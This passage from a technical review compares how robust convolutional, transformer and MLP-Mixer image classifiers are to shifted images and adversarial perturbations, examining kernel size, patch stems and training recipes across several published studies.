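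The small Robust-ResNets fall short of DeiT-S most clearly on ImageNet-A. At the usual image size of 224 pixels a side, they score between 11.8% and 14.0%, against 19.9% for DeiT-S. Enlarging the images to 320 pixels raises their scores to between 19.0% and 22.3%, still below DeiT-S's 23.6%.

Neither large patches nor a coarse final grid can explain the failure alone. DeiT-S also uses 16×16 patches, and ConvNeXt-T, which scores 24.2% at 224 pixels, also ends with a 7×7 grid. Of the three designs, only the Robust-ResNets combine the two, and the combination may lose small objects. Testing a Robust-ResNet with an ordinary stem on ImageNet-A would help settle the question, but Wang and colleagues report no such test. In Kim and colleagues' tests, enlarging the images from 224 to 384 pixels raised the clean accuracy of a ViT-B with 16×16 patches by two points but lowered its accuracy on noisy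 images by two points.

### Is a Robust-ResNet better than a ConvNeXt?

The small Robust-ResNets perform about as well as ConvNeXt-T on shifted images. In Wang and colleagues' tests, only Up-Inverted beats ConvNeXt-T on all four kinds of shift (corruptions, stylized images, renditions and sketches), by 0.7 to 1.5 points. The other three trail ConvNeXt-T on renditions and sketches.

ConvNeXt-T's clean accuracy is also 2.2 to 3.1 points higher. Effective robustness therefore favours the Robust-ResNets, because they lose less accuracy under the shift. If the ImageNet-C scores are plain error rates, corruption adds 20.1 points to Up-Inverted's error and 23.7 to ConvNeXt-T's. But someone choosing a model would normally prefer ConvNeXt-T, which is about as good on shifted images, better on ordinary ones, and at least ten points ahead on ImageNet-A.

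The same holds for larger models. In Liu and colleagues' tests, ConvNeXt-B scored 0.8 points higher on renditions and 0.4 points higher on sketches than the best Robust-ResNets at that scale. It also used less computation and was about two points more accurate on clean images.

The ablations are more useful for explaining ConvNeXt's robustness than for replacing ConvNeXt. Up-Inverted with a larger kernel, fewer layers and the original ResNet stem is close to ConvNeXt's design, and it scores within 1.3 points of ConvNeXt-T on corruptions, renditions and sketches. ConvNeXt's 4×4 patches probably contribute little, since such patches had almost no effect on the CNNs that Wang and colleagues tested. ConvNeXt-T scores three points higher on stylized images, possibly because of its different training recipe or its GELU activations.

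### Newer design changes

More recent work has gone beyond reducing the number of activations and removed them altogether. Wang, Gregory and Chrysos (2026), in *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition*, replaced the activation in each block with the product of two linear layers:

PolyMLP(x) = W_o((W_a x) ∗ (W_b x))

W_a, W_b and W_o are matrices of learned weights, and ∗ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The output contains products of pairs of inputs, so the layer is non-linear without a function such as ReLU or GELU. Their convolution layer similarly multiplies the output of a 3×3 filter by that of a filter that covers a 9×9 area. Early versions were unstable because multiplying large numbers produces still larger ones, so the network scales down each layer's contribution by a learned factor between zero and one.

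The purely convolutional version, CPolyNeXt-S, reaches 83.9% on ImageNet with 4.8 billion operations, 1.8 points more than ConvNeXt-T with slightly more computation. Its mCE of 47.9 is 5.3 points lower than ConvNeXt-T's, and it leads by 10.9 points on ImageNet-A (35.1%) and 2.2 on ImageNet-R (49.4%). Putting activations back lowered its accuracy. Every PolyNeXt block still has a non-linear step between its linear layers, so this does not contradict the finding about where to place a single activation. It is unclear how much of the robustness comes from that step, because CPolyNeXt-S is also a better classifier to begin with, has narrower layers stacked deeper, and trains with stronger regularization than the networks it builds on.

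Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, made a change to ConvNeXt that was not borrowed from transformers. Their ConvNeXt-C4 is equivariant to quarter-turns, meaning that rotating the input by 90 degrees rotates the feature maps and reorders their channels in a predictable way. An ordinary CNN has this property only for shifts. The channels form four groups, one per orientation, that share the same 7×7 filters in rotated form, which cuts the parameters from 50 million to 8 million. Trained from scratch on nine datasets of 3,300 to 262,000 images, ConvNeXt-C4 beat ConvNeXt by 10.3 points on average.

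ConvNeXt-C4 also led on three natural shifts after training from scratch. Its lead was 15.3 points when models trained on one collection of pet photographs classified dogs from another, 2.3 points on tissue slides from other hospitals, and 1.5 points on a second collection of scenes. The leads on the original datasets were similar, at 15.2, 1.8 and 2.7 points. The equivariant network was therefore a better classifier when data was scarce, but it was hardly more robust to the shifts themselves.

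Hölzl and colleagues estimate that the advantage of rotation equivariance shrinks by 9.7 points for each tenfold increase in the number of training images and reaches zero at about 267,000 images. ImageNet has 1.3 million, and the ordinary ConvNeXt led by 4.45 points on ImageNetV2. They did not test corruptions, renditions or sketches, so their experiments don't show whether rotation equivariance would help on the test sets where transformers first showed their lead.

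## Do larger convolution kernels add robustness?

ConvNeXt and the Robust-ResNets use larger kernels than a ResNet's 3×3, so each convolution takes in more of the image, as self-attention does. When researchers increased only the kernel size, accuracy rose on both clean and shifted images, and most of the gain came by the time kernels reached 13×13. Because accuracy rose on both, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement on shifted images is robustness and how much is better classification in general.

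### Why a stack of small filters sees little of the image

The receptive field of a position in a feature map is the part of the image that can affect its value. Without downsampling, n layers of k×k kernels have a receptive field n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide. Fifteen 3×3 layers therefore cover 31×31 pixels, the same area as one 31×31 layer.

The pixels in that area do not count equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. They call the region with a non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. A central pixel affects the output through many paths across the layers, while a corner pixel has only one. In one dimension, for example, four layers of width 2 cover five pixels, which have 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths to the output. As layers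 accumulate, the pattern approaches a bell curve. If all the weights in a kernel are equal, its standard deviation is

σ = √(n(k² − 1) ÷ 12)

This gives a spread of 3.2 pixels for fifteen 3×3 layers and 8.9 pixels for one 31×31 layer. Matching the large kernel would take 120 layers of 3×3, because the spread grows in proportion to kernel size but only with the square root of depth.

The formula ignores activations and learned weights, but trained networks also have effective receptive fields much smaller than their theoretical ones. In a ResNet that Luo and colleagues trained to label street scenes, the theoretical receptive field was 505 pixels wide, while the effective one was about 100 pixels wide before training and about 150 afterwards. They also found that downsampling enlarges the effective receptive field and that skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, shrink it.

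In *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built RepLKNet, a CNN with kernels of up to 31×31. They measured the central square that holds half of the pixels' total influence on the middle of the last feature map. This square covered 3.2% of the image for ResNet-101, 3.9% for the much deeper ResNet-152, and 43.2% for RepLKNet-31. The exact percentages depend on the logarithmic scale they used for influence, but the difference between the two designs is very large.

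### Why depthwise convolution makes large kernels affordable

An ordinary k×k convolution with C input and C output channels has k²C² weights, and a depthwise convolution has k²C. With 384 channels, enlarging the kernel from 3×3 to 31×31 increases the number of weights from 1.3 million to 142 million in an ordinary layer, and from about 3,500 to 369,000 in a depthwise layer. In RepLKNet, replacing 3×3 kernels with kernels of 31×31, 29×29, 27×27 and 13×13 in the four stages increased computation by 18.6% and parameters by 10.4%.

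Operation counts can understate the time a large kernel takes. Ding and colleagues timed 24 depthwise layers on a 64×64 grid. In standard software, the layers took 70 milliseconds with 3×3 kernels and 3,090 milliseconds with 31×31 kernels. Their own implementation cut the 31×31 time to 432 milliseconds.

Wang and colleagues report that enlarging the depthwise kernels from 3×3 to 13×13 typically adds 0.3 billion operations to a network that uses about 4.6 billion, but 1.4 billion with the Inverted block. The Inverted block is the only one whose depthwise layer filters the widened feature map, which has 384 channels in the first stage instead of 96.

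A depthwise convolution needs k² multiplications per channel at each position, so a 13×13 kernel needs 169 − 9 = 160 more than a 3×3 kernel. For the narrow blocks, the extra cost is:

| Stage | Positions | Channels | Extra operations per block (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56×56 | 96 | 48.2 |
| 2 | 28×28 | 192 | 24.1 |
| 3 | 14×14 | 384 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 7×7 | 768 | 6.0 |

With ResNet-50's 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks per stage, the total is 0.33 billion operations. Quadrupling the channels would raise it to 1.32 billion. Wang and colleagues adjusted the number of third-stage blocks, which probably explains the small remaining difference. The table also shows why large kernels need fewer operations with a 16×16 patch stem, which reduces the first stage from 3,136 positions to 196.

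### Changing only the kernel size

Wang and colleagues tested kernels of 5×5, 7×7, 9×9, 11×11 and 13×13 in their four blocks. Larger kernels generally improved both clean accuracy and robustness, but the gains levelled off at the largest sizes. They published the results as curves without the underlying numbers. They concede that the comparison is somewhat unfair for the Inverted block, whose computation rises by about 30%.

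Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give figures for a similar experiment in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*. They trained ConvNeXt-T on ImageNet for 120 epochs with each of five kernel sizes and changed nothing else.

| Kernel | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 79.4 | 5.2 | 28.9 |
| 7×7 | 80.7 | 7.8 | 29.9 |
| 13×13 | 81.3 | 9.9 | 31.0 |
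| 31×31 | 81.4 | 10.2 | 31.3 |
| 51×51 | 81.6 | 10.7 | 31.8 |

The 2.9-point gain on ImageNet-R is only slightly larger than the 2.2-point gain on clean images, so much of it may come from better classification overall. Accuracy on ImageNet-A doubles, but scores on that set rise steeply with general accuracy. Chen and colleagues argue that enlarging kernels beyond 13×13 still adds robustness while barely improving clean accuracy, citing a gain of 0.8 points on each shifted set against 0.3 on clean images. Those differences are small for a single series of training runs, and the experiment does not include corrupted images.

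Part of the levelling-off may come from training difficulties. When Ding and colleagues enlarged the kernels of MobileNet V2, a small CNN, accuracy fell from 72.7% at 9×9 to 72.5% at 13×13. Structural re-parameterization with a parallel 3×3 branch raised these scores to 73.1% and 73.2%, respectively. The same technique let Wang and colleagues train their Inverted network with an 11×11 kernel. But RepLKNet uses the branch throughout and still plateaus, with clean accuracy of 83.0% for 13×13 kernels and 83.1% for the largest ones.

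### RepLKNet against BiT and vision transformers

Chen and colleagues also compared RepLKNet-31B, which has 79 million parameters, with ResNet-50, BiT and two ViTs on six benchmarks. All the models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The table shows three of the benchmarks and adds ConvNeXt-B, which they tested later in the study.

| Model | Kernel | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-C, strongest corruptions (%) |
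|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R152×4 | 3×3 | 85.4 | 13.2 | 33.8 | 39.9 |
| ViT-L | none | 85.2 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 49.9 |
| RepLKNet-31B | 31×31 | 85.2 | 29.4 | 43.9 | 49.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 7×7 | 85.8 | 33.9 | 45.5 | 53.2 |

RepLKNet is far ahead of BiT and roughly level with the much larger ViT-L. But ConvNeXt-B, which has a 7×7 kernel, beats RepLKNet on all three shifted sets, so kernel size does not determine the ranking. These scores are comparable only with others from the same study. Pinto and colleagues measured 62.5% for ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet-R, against 45.5% here, perhaps because Chen and colleagues let the models choose among all 1,000 categories instead of the 200 in the test set.

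RepLKNet also did better than the ViTs on the other three benchmarks. On ImageNet-O, the set of unfamiliar objects, it scored 78.9, compared with 68.0 for ViT-B. On ImageNet-P, where the main score reflects how often the prediction flips along a sequence of slightly changed images, RepLKNet scored 29.2 and ViT-L 33.1 (lower is better). On ImageNet-9, replacing a background from the same category with one from a random category lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for RepLKNet, 6.8 for ViT-L and 4.6 for BiT. BiT has only 3×3 kernels, so its small loss suggests that large kernels aren't necessary for this kind of robustness.

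One of the main results is doubtful. Chen and colleagues report an mCE on ImageNet-C of 36.5 for RepLKNet and 45.5 for ViT-L, although the two models perform almost equally under the strongest corruptions. Paul and Chen had already published the ViT-L figure, but the RepLKNet figure, like the scores of Bai and colleagues, may be a plain error rate that was not divided by AlexNet's. If so, the equivalent mCE would be about 47, which would fit the near tie.

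None of these comparisons isolates the effect of kernel size, because RepLKNet also differs from BiT in its blocks, activations, stem and training recipe. Chen and colleagues tested that effect directly by replacing all of RepLKNet's large kernels with 3×3 kernels and retraining the network.

| Test | RepLKNet, large kernels | RepLKNet, 3×3 kernels | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (%) | 29.4 | 14.6 | 26.7 |
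| ImageNet-R (%) | 43.9 | 32.9 | 38.0 |
| ImageNet-C, strongest corruptions (%) | 49.2 | 39.1 | 42.2 |
| ImageNet-O (higher is better) | 78.9 | 51.6 | 68.0 |
| Points lost with half of the foreground hidden | 25.1 | 61.8 | 44.4 |
| Points lost to high-frequency noise | 5.0 | 10.6 | 6.6 |

These drops are much larger than those in the ConvNeXt experiment, and pre-training may be the reason. Chen and colleagues kept the same augmentation and training schedule, but they write that they lacked the resources to compare kernel sizes on ImageNet-21k. If the 3×3 network was trained on ImageNet alone, the comparison mixes the effect of the kernel with that of the extra data. Pre-training raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy on ImageNet-R by 11 points in the figures of Liu and Pinto, which is the same size as the gap here. The ConvNeXt experiment is therefore the better guide to the effect of kernel size.

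### Occlusion, noise and kernel patterns

Chen and colleagues ran further experiments to explain RepLKNet's robustness. They divided images into 16×16-pixel patches and blacked out between 10% and 90% of them, choosing patches at random, from the foreground, or from the background. With half the patches missing at random, the accuracy of ordinary CNNs collapsed, while RepLKNet and the ViTs stayed much more accurate. RepLKNet overtook the ViTs when most of the image was missing and had a clear lead when the foreground was hidden.

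They also added random noise in narrow frequency bands. ResNet-50 was most sensitive to high frequencies, as in Shao and colleagues' work on attacks, and the ViTs were most sensitive to low ones. RepLKNet lost no more than 6% across most of the range. These tests change the image, so they show what damages each network, but they don't show that kernel size causes the differences. Only the retrained 3×3 network provides evidence about the effect of kernel size, and its pre-training is uncertain.

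The remaining experiments describe trained networks. For each kernel, Chen and colleagues computed the average distance of its weights from the centre, counting larger weights more heavily. RepLKNet's early layers had both compact and widely spread kernels, and its later layers had mostly spread ones. ViTs similarly progress from a mixture of local and global attention to mostly global attention. RepLKNet's early feature maps also varied less than those of ResNet-50 or the ViTs. Either property might contribute to robustness, but these findings are correlations because nobody altered either property to see whether robustness changed.

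Deleting a random third of the blocks from trained networks cut ViT-B's accuracy to nearly zero, while RepLKNet and ViT-L kept about 75%. ViT-B has half as many blocks as the other two, which could explain its larger drop even if kernel size had no effect.

### Shape and texture

Ding and colleagues found that large kernels make a CNN rely more on shape. On images whose shape and texture conflict, RepLKNet-31B classified by shape more often than Swin-B, while a version with only 3×3 kernels behaved almost the same as ResNet-152. The two versions of RepLKNet share a layout, so the difference between them is fairly good evidence that kernel size affects shape bias. *UniRepLKNet* (2023) reports that its later large-kernel CNN made 20% more of its decisions by shape than RepLKNet did, but the two networks differ in more than their kernels.

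Ding and colleagues suggest that shape bias depends on the effective receptive field rather than on attention itself. This would explain why Swin, with its local windows, has a low shape bias and ViTs have a high one. But in Pinto and colleagues' results, the smaller of the two ViTs classified images by shape no more often than the ConvNeXts did, so receptive field can't be the only influence.

A preference for shape should help most when an image's texture is misleading. Wang and colleagues' results fit this expectation for networks that already had 16×16 patches and fewer activation and normalization layers. In these networks, a larger kernel raised accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet by 1.3 to 2.4 points for all four block designs. The error on ImageNet-C changed by less than a point, rising for two designs and falling for two.

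Large kernels also help more on tasks that need context from a wide area. In RepLKNet, the largest kernels raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.0 point over 3×3 kernels, but raised the semantic segmentation overlap score (mIoU) by 3.1 points. A follow-up, *Scaling Up Your Kernels* (2024), therefore recommends judging large-kernel networks by such tasks rather than by ImageNet accuracy.

### Large kernels under attack

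Chen and colleagues conclude that large-kernel networks are inherently more robust to adversarial attacks, but their tests are too weak to support this. They attacked models without adversarial training. Under a single-step attack with an l-infinity limit of 0.3, RepLKNet kept 35.7% accuracy, while ViT and ResNet-50 fell to about zero. Even if the limit applies to pixel values after the usual normalization, it is about four times the standard 4/255, and networks with ordinary training already have almost no robust accuracy at 4/255. RepLKNet's score therefore probably reflects a failure of the attack. RepLKNet also led under PGD with much smaller limits, but Chen and colleagues did not confirm this with AutoAttack.

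They also used TAIG, an attack that computes adversarial images on one model and tests them on another. With a limit of 0.03, it fooled RepLKNet 39.2% of the time, BiT 44.6% and ResNet-50 47.7%. The success rates against ViT-L and ViT-B were higher, at 54.9% and 62.3%. But the CNNs were tested on images computed on ViT-B, and the ViTs on images computed on RepLKNet, so the attack on the ViTs may have been stronger.

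Large kernels appear less useful in adversarially trained networks. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found that larger kernels did not generally make ResNets more robust under this training, and kept 3×3 as the preferred size. Its main results are on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, so large kernels may have helped less there than they would on ImageNet.

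## How robust is MLP-Mixer, which uses neither attention nor ordinary convolution?

Each spatial layer in MLP-Mixer covers the whole image, like a convolution with the largest possible kernel. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) describes a network built entirely from multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are pairs of fully connected layers with a GELU between them. On corrupted images, Mixer does better than a conventionally trained ResNet-50 but much worse than vision transformers. Under very small adversarial perturbations, it is about as robust as a ViT trained on the same images. Few of these comparisons matched the networks' size, training recipe and pre-training.

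### Token mixing and channel mixing

Mixer begins with the same patchify stem as a ViT, which turns the image into a table X with one row per patch and one column per channel. Mixer-B/16, the version that most studies test, has 196 patches, 768 channels and 12 layers. Each layer applies two MLPs in turn:

U[all patches, i] = X[all patches, i] + W₂ σ(W₁ LayerNorm(X)[all patches, i]), for each channel i

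Y[j, all channels] = U[j, all channels] + W₄ σ(W₃ LayerNorm(U)[j, all channels]), for each patch j

Here σ is the GELU function and the W's are matrices of learned weights. The upper formula is token mixing, which takes one channel at a time and combines its values from all 196 patches, using the same W₁ and W₂ for every channel. The lower formula is channel mixing, which combines the 768 values of a single patch, as the small network in a ViT block does. In Mixer-B/16, token mixing has about 150,000 weights per layer, compared with 4.7 million for channel mixing.

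Tolstikhin and colleagues call Mixer "a very special CNN". Channel mixing is the same operation as a 1×1 convolution. Token mixing corresponds to a depthwise convolution with a kernel as large as the image, except that all channels share the same kernels. Typical CNNs, however, are not special cases of Mixer. Mixer also lacks a CNN's built-in assumption that neighbouring patches are related. When Tolstikhin and colleagues shuffled the patches of every image in the same way, Mixer learned just as well, while a ResNet-50's accuracy dropped sharply.

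Comparing Mixer with a ViT helps test how much attention matters because the two share many other features, including the patchify stem, layer normalization, GELU, constant resolution and mixing across the whole image. The main difference is that a ViT computes its mixing weights from each image, while Mixer's stay fixed after training.

Mixer is also a weaker classifier, which complicates the test. After 300 epochs on ImageNet alone, Mixer-B/16 reached 76.4% accuracy and ViT-B/16 reached 79.7%. Although the two had similar training losses, Mixer overfitted more. The gap shrinks with enough data. After pre-training on JFT-300M, the largest Mixer reached 86.3% and the corresponding ViT 86.7%.

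### Corrupted images

Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) tested published models on ImageNet-C in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*. The last column is accuracy on clean images minus accuracy on corrupted ones.

| Network | Training images | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | mCE (lower is better) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1 | 39.2 | 76.7 | 37.0 |
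| Mixer-B/16 | ImageNet | 76.5 | 47.0 | 67.4 | 29.5 |
| Mixer-L/16 | ImageNet | 71.8 | 40.5 | 75.8 | 31.3 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | About a billion hashtagged photos, then ImageNet | 81.2 | 52.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 81.4 | 58.9 | 52.0 | 22.6 |

Mixer-B/16 loses 7.5 points less than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, from almost the same clean accuracy. The training recipe could explain the whole difference. Tolstikhin and colleagues trained Mixer with RandAugment, MixUp, dropout and stochastic depth, while the ResNet-50 scores here come from the old recipe. If Wang and colleagues report plain error rates, the ResNet-50 they trained with DeiT's recipe lost 29.6 points, the same as Mixer-B/16.

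Pre-training can't fully explain why the ViT does better than Mixer, however. DeiT-S was trained on ImageNet alone and has 22 million parameters to Mixer-B/16's 59 million, yet it also lost only 22.6 points. Some of Mixer's deficit must therefore come from its design, or from a training recipe that suits it less well than DeiT's suits DeiT.

Morrison, Gilby and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Corruption Robustness*, compared 20 published models (four CNNs, 14 vision transformers and two Mixers). They counted only severities 2 and 5 and did not divide by AlexNet's errors, so their figures are comparable only with one another. Mixer-B had an error of 65.5 and the smallest DeiT 60.1, although their clean accuracies were within a point of each other and Mixer-B had about 12 times as many parameters. ResNet-50 and Mixer-B had identical errors of 65.54, which may be a coincidence or a copying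 mistake. Both Mixers scored about 3.5 points lower on clean images than Tolstikhin and colleagues had reported, so Morrison and colleagues may not have prepared the images the way the models require.

The same study measured how often each model chose the shape over the texture when the two conflicted. Mixer-B chose the shape 36.9% of the time, between ResNet-50 (26.2%) and a base-size ViT (49.1%). Morrison and colleagues conclude that models with more shape bias are generally more robust to corruption. Mixer-B is an exception, since it has more shape bias than the smallest DeiT (29.4%) but also a higher corruption error. Swin-T is another, with less shape bias (25.2%) than ResNet-50 but a far lower error (50.7).

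### A matched recipe that favours CNNs

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) came closest to a matched comparison in *RobustART*. They trained 49 architectures on ImageNet for 100 epochs with the same light augmentation and no pre-training. They still had to use different optimizers, because Mixers and transformers fail to train with SGD, which works well for CNNs. They concluded that CNNs are the most robust to natural corruptions, followed by transformers and then Mixers.

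| Network | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.3 | 41.4 | 34.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 66.7 | 30.0 | 36.7 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 62.6 | 26.6 | 36.0 |

Tang and colleagues describe the ImageNet-C scores as 100 minus the mCE, but they are probably plain accuracies, because ResNet-50's score is close to the plain accuracy that Benz and colleagues measured. All three networks lose nearly the same number of points on corrupted images, so the CNN's lead there comes mostly from its higher clean accuracy. That clean accuracy reflects a short training recipe without the heavy augmentation that ViTs and Mixers need. Adding AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of an image, raised Mixer-B/16 from 26.6% to 40.3% on ImageNet-C, but ResNet-50 only from 41.4% to 44.3%.

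The optimizer also matters. *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (2021) used sharpness-aware minimization, which favours weights whose close neighbours also have a low loss. Trained this way on ImageNet alone, a small ViT beat ResNet-50 by 1.4 points on clean images and 6.5 on ImageNet-C, reversing the ranking Tang and colleagues found. The method also improved Mixers substantially.

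### Attacks on ordinarily trained Mixers

Benz and colleagues attacked their models with 20 steps of PGD on an ImageNet-like set of images from a 2017 competition. The table shows accuracy under l-infinity perturbation limits of up to 1/255. The three networks trained only on ImageNet have nearly equal accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test set (76.1% to 76.7%), but not on the competition images.

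| Network | No attack (%) | 0.1/255 (%) | 0.3/255 (%) | 0.5/255 (%) | 1/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.0 | 64.2 | 13.7 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 86.2 | 70.5 | 36.6 | 18.0 | 3.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.6 | 70.8 | 31.7 | 12.9 | 3.2 |
| ViT-B/16, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | 90.7 | 77.4 | 36.4 | 13.5 | 2.5 |

Benz and colleagues place Mixer between CNNs and ViTs in robustness, but this fits the pre-trained ViTs better than the ViT trained on the same images as Mixer. Mixer-B/16 matches that ViT's accuracy at the smallest perturbation limit and is about five points more accurate at 0.3/255 and 0.5/255. At 3/255, every model's accuracy is below 1%.

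Differences in training and the choice of attack probably explain part of Mixer's large lead over ResNet-50. In Bai and colleagues' more closely matched comparison, DeiT-S led ResNet-50 by only 4.3 points. The C&W attack searches for the smallest change that fools a model. The average l2 size of that change was 0.375 for Mixer-B/16, 0.371 for ResNet-50 and 0.408 for the ViT trained on ImageNet alone, so by this measure Mixer was about as robust as ResNet-50.

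Benz and colleagues also tested universal perturbations, single patterns that an attacker adds to every image. With a limit of 10/255, a pattern computed on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 on 12.2% of images, ResNet-18 on 63.4% and Mixer-B/16 on 95.4%. They conclude that Mixer is extremely vulnerable to such patterns but have no explanation. The result needs replication, because patterns from six quite different models fooled both Mixers at almost the same rate, between 95.3% and 96.0%, and a fault in the test could produce such a constant rate. Ordinary adversarial images from ResNet-50 fooled Mixer-B/16 only 28.4% of the time, even with a larger limit of 16/255.

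CNNs may be weaker because they respond to a pattern wherever it appears. Benz and colleagues trained three small networks of similar size to tell a vertical stripe from a horizontal one. Fooling the CNN took an average l2 change of 12.6, compared with 25.1 for a fully connected network and 27.8 for a ViT. The attack covered the CNN's image with repeated stripes but put a single stripe in the centre of the fully connected network's image. The fully connected network also has no attention, so the experiment suggests that the CNN's weakness comes more from reusing filters at every position than from lacking attention. However, the experiment used only two images, and under another attack the ViT was more than twice as robust as the fully connected network.

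### Mixer after adversarial training

Tang and colleagues also trained Mixer-B/16 and ViT-B/16 on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They then ran several attacks on each image and counted it as robust only if the model resisted all of them. They scored only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack, so their scores are higher than ordinary robust accuracy. The three attack strengths correspond to l-infinity limits of 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255, together with l1 and l2 attacks.

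| Network | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Weak attacks (%) | Medium attacks (%) | Strong attacks (%) | ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Ordinary | 66.7 | 22.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Half adversarial | 70.0 | 51.7 | 22.3 | 7.6 | 42.3 |
| Mixer-B/16 | Ordinary | 62.6 | 19.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 26.6 |
| Mixer-B/16 | Half adversarial | 68.3 | 32.4 | 13.5 | 7.2 | 38.4 |

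Adversarial training helps Mixer on every measure, but it helps the ViT much more against weak and medium attacks. Under weak attacks, the gap between them grows from 2.4 to 19.3 points. Unusually, both networks also become more accurate on clean images, perhaps because the attacked images substitute for the strong augmentation that this recipe lacks. When Tang and colleagues trained the ViT with a full transformer recipe, adversarial training with a much smaller perturbation limit slightly lowered its clean accuracy, from 75.1% to 74.7%.

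*Robustness Reprogramming for Representation Learning* (2024) replaced the usual matrix multiplication in Mixer's layers with a non-linear operation. On CIFAR-10, a small eight-block Mixer fell from 79.0% clean accuracy to 0.0% under PGD at 8/255, while the modified version kept 20.6%. This result would need confirmation with AutoAttack.

### ConvMixer

*Patches Are All You Need?* (2022) introduced ConvMixer, which keeps Mixer's patches and constant resolution but mixes positions with ordinary depthwise convolutions. An activation and batch normalization follow its patchify stem, and each block applies a depthwise convolution and then a 1×1 convolution. With 1,536 channels, 20 blocks, 7×7 patches and 9×9 kernels, ConvMixer has 52 million parameters and reaches 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet.

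The evidence on ConvMixer's robustness concerns adversarial attacks rather than shifted images. *On the Adversarial Transferability of ConvMixer Models* (Iijima, Tanaka and colleagues, 2022) used AutoAttack to compute adversarial images on one model and test them on another, and found ConvMixer weak against them. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) compared ConvMixers with learned spatial filters to ConvMixers that kept random spatial filters and learned only the channel mixing. The models with random filters were more robust to attack, and smoothing the filters increased robustness further without lowering clean accuracy. Training the spatial filters therefore seems to make them more vulnerable, possibly because they learn shortcuts, although the experiments did not identify the cause.

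### Does the missing attention explain Mixer's weakness?

Mixer's results on corrupted images show that large patches and global mixing are not enough to match a transformer. This fits the stem experiments on CNNs, where 16×16 patches closed only part of the gap. Mixer's lack of attention could explain the difference, but Mixer also shares its token-mixing weights across channels and overfits more than a ViT. None of these studies trained a Mixer, a ViT and a CNN of similar size on the same data with a recipe tuned for each.

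Results from other MLP networks make attention a less likely explanation for the robustness gap. *CycleMLP* (2021) reports an mCE of 78.8 for a Mixer of unstated size, 66.0 for ResMLP-12, 54.6 for DeiT-S and 53.7 for the attention-free CycleMLP-S. According to the survey *Are we ready for a new paradigm shift?* (2021), ResMLP differs from Mixer mainly in using one fully connected layer instead of two for token mixing, and a learned rescaling instead of layer normalization. Design and training details can evidently bring an attention-free network from far behind DeiT-S to level with it. The Robust-ResNets of Wang and colleagues also reached that level without attention.

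A comparison of two newer networks suggests that attention plays a larger role on ImageNet-A. *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (2022) introduced ConvFormer, which mixes positions only with convolution, and CAFormer, which also uses attention. The smallest ConvFormer slightly beat ConvNeXt-T, with 25.3% on ImageNet-A and 48.7% on ImageNet-R. At about 100 million parameters, CAFormer reached 48.5% on ImageNet-A, while Wang and colleagues, in their work on activation-free networks, report 40.1% for the ConvFormer of the same size. If both were trained only on ImageNet, attention accounts for much of the 8.4-point gap, although ImageNet-A also magnifies small differences in clean accuracy. On ImageNet-C, the activation-free CNN CPolyNeXt-L roughly matched the large CAFormer (42.5 against 42.6) with 57 million parameters instead of 99 million.

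## Does coping with shifted images protect a model against attacks, or the reverse?

Coping well with shifted images gives a network almost no protection against adversarial attacks of the usual size. Training a network against attacks usually raises its accuracy on renditions and stylized images, but it lowers accuracy on clean photographs, on objects in unusual settings and, for most networks, on corrupted images.

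### Networks with ordinary training under attack

Early evidence that vision transformers resist attacks came from comparisons like that of Shao and colleagues, in which a small ViT kept much higher accuracy under attack than a CNN. They used AutoAttack, so a weak attack does not explain the result, but their perturbation limit was tiny and the networks differed in size and training. When Bai and colleagues matched the networks more closely, the lead shrank to a few points, and at a perturbation limit of 4/255 the accuracy of both networks fell to zero.

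Which of two models is more robust can depend on how large a perturbation the attacker is allowed. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) measured robust accuracy across a range of perturbation limits for the 55 ImageNet models in their benchmark, ARES-Bench. For each of 1,000 test images, they searched for the smallest perturbation that made the model misclassify it, then counted how many images the model still classified correctly at each limit. One ResNet-152, trained against larger perturbations than the others, had 41.0% accuracy at 4/255, behind another ResNet-152 with 46.7%, but it was ahead at 8/255. Liu, Dong and colleagues also attribute conflicting results on transformers to different limits. Tang and colleagues had found transformers more robust than CNNs, while another group saw no advantage.

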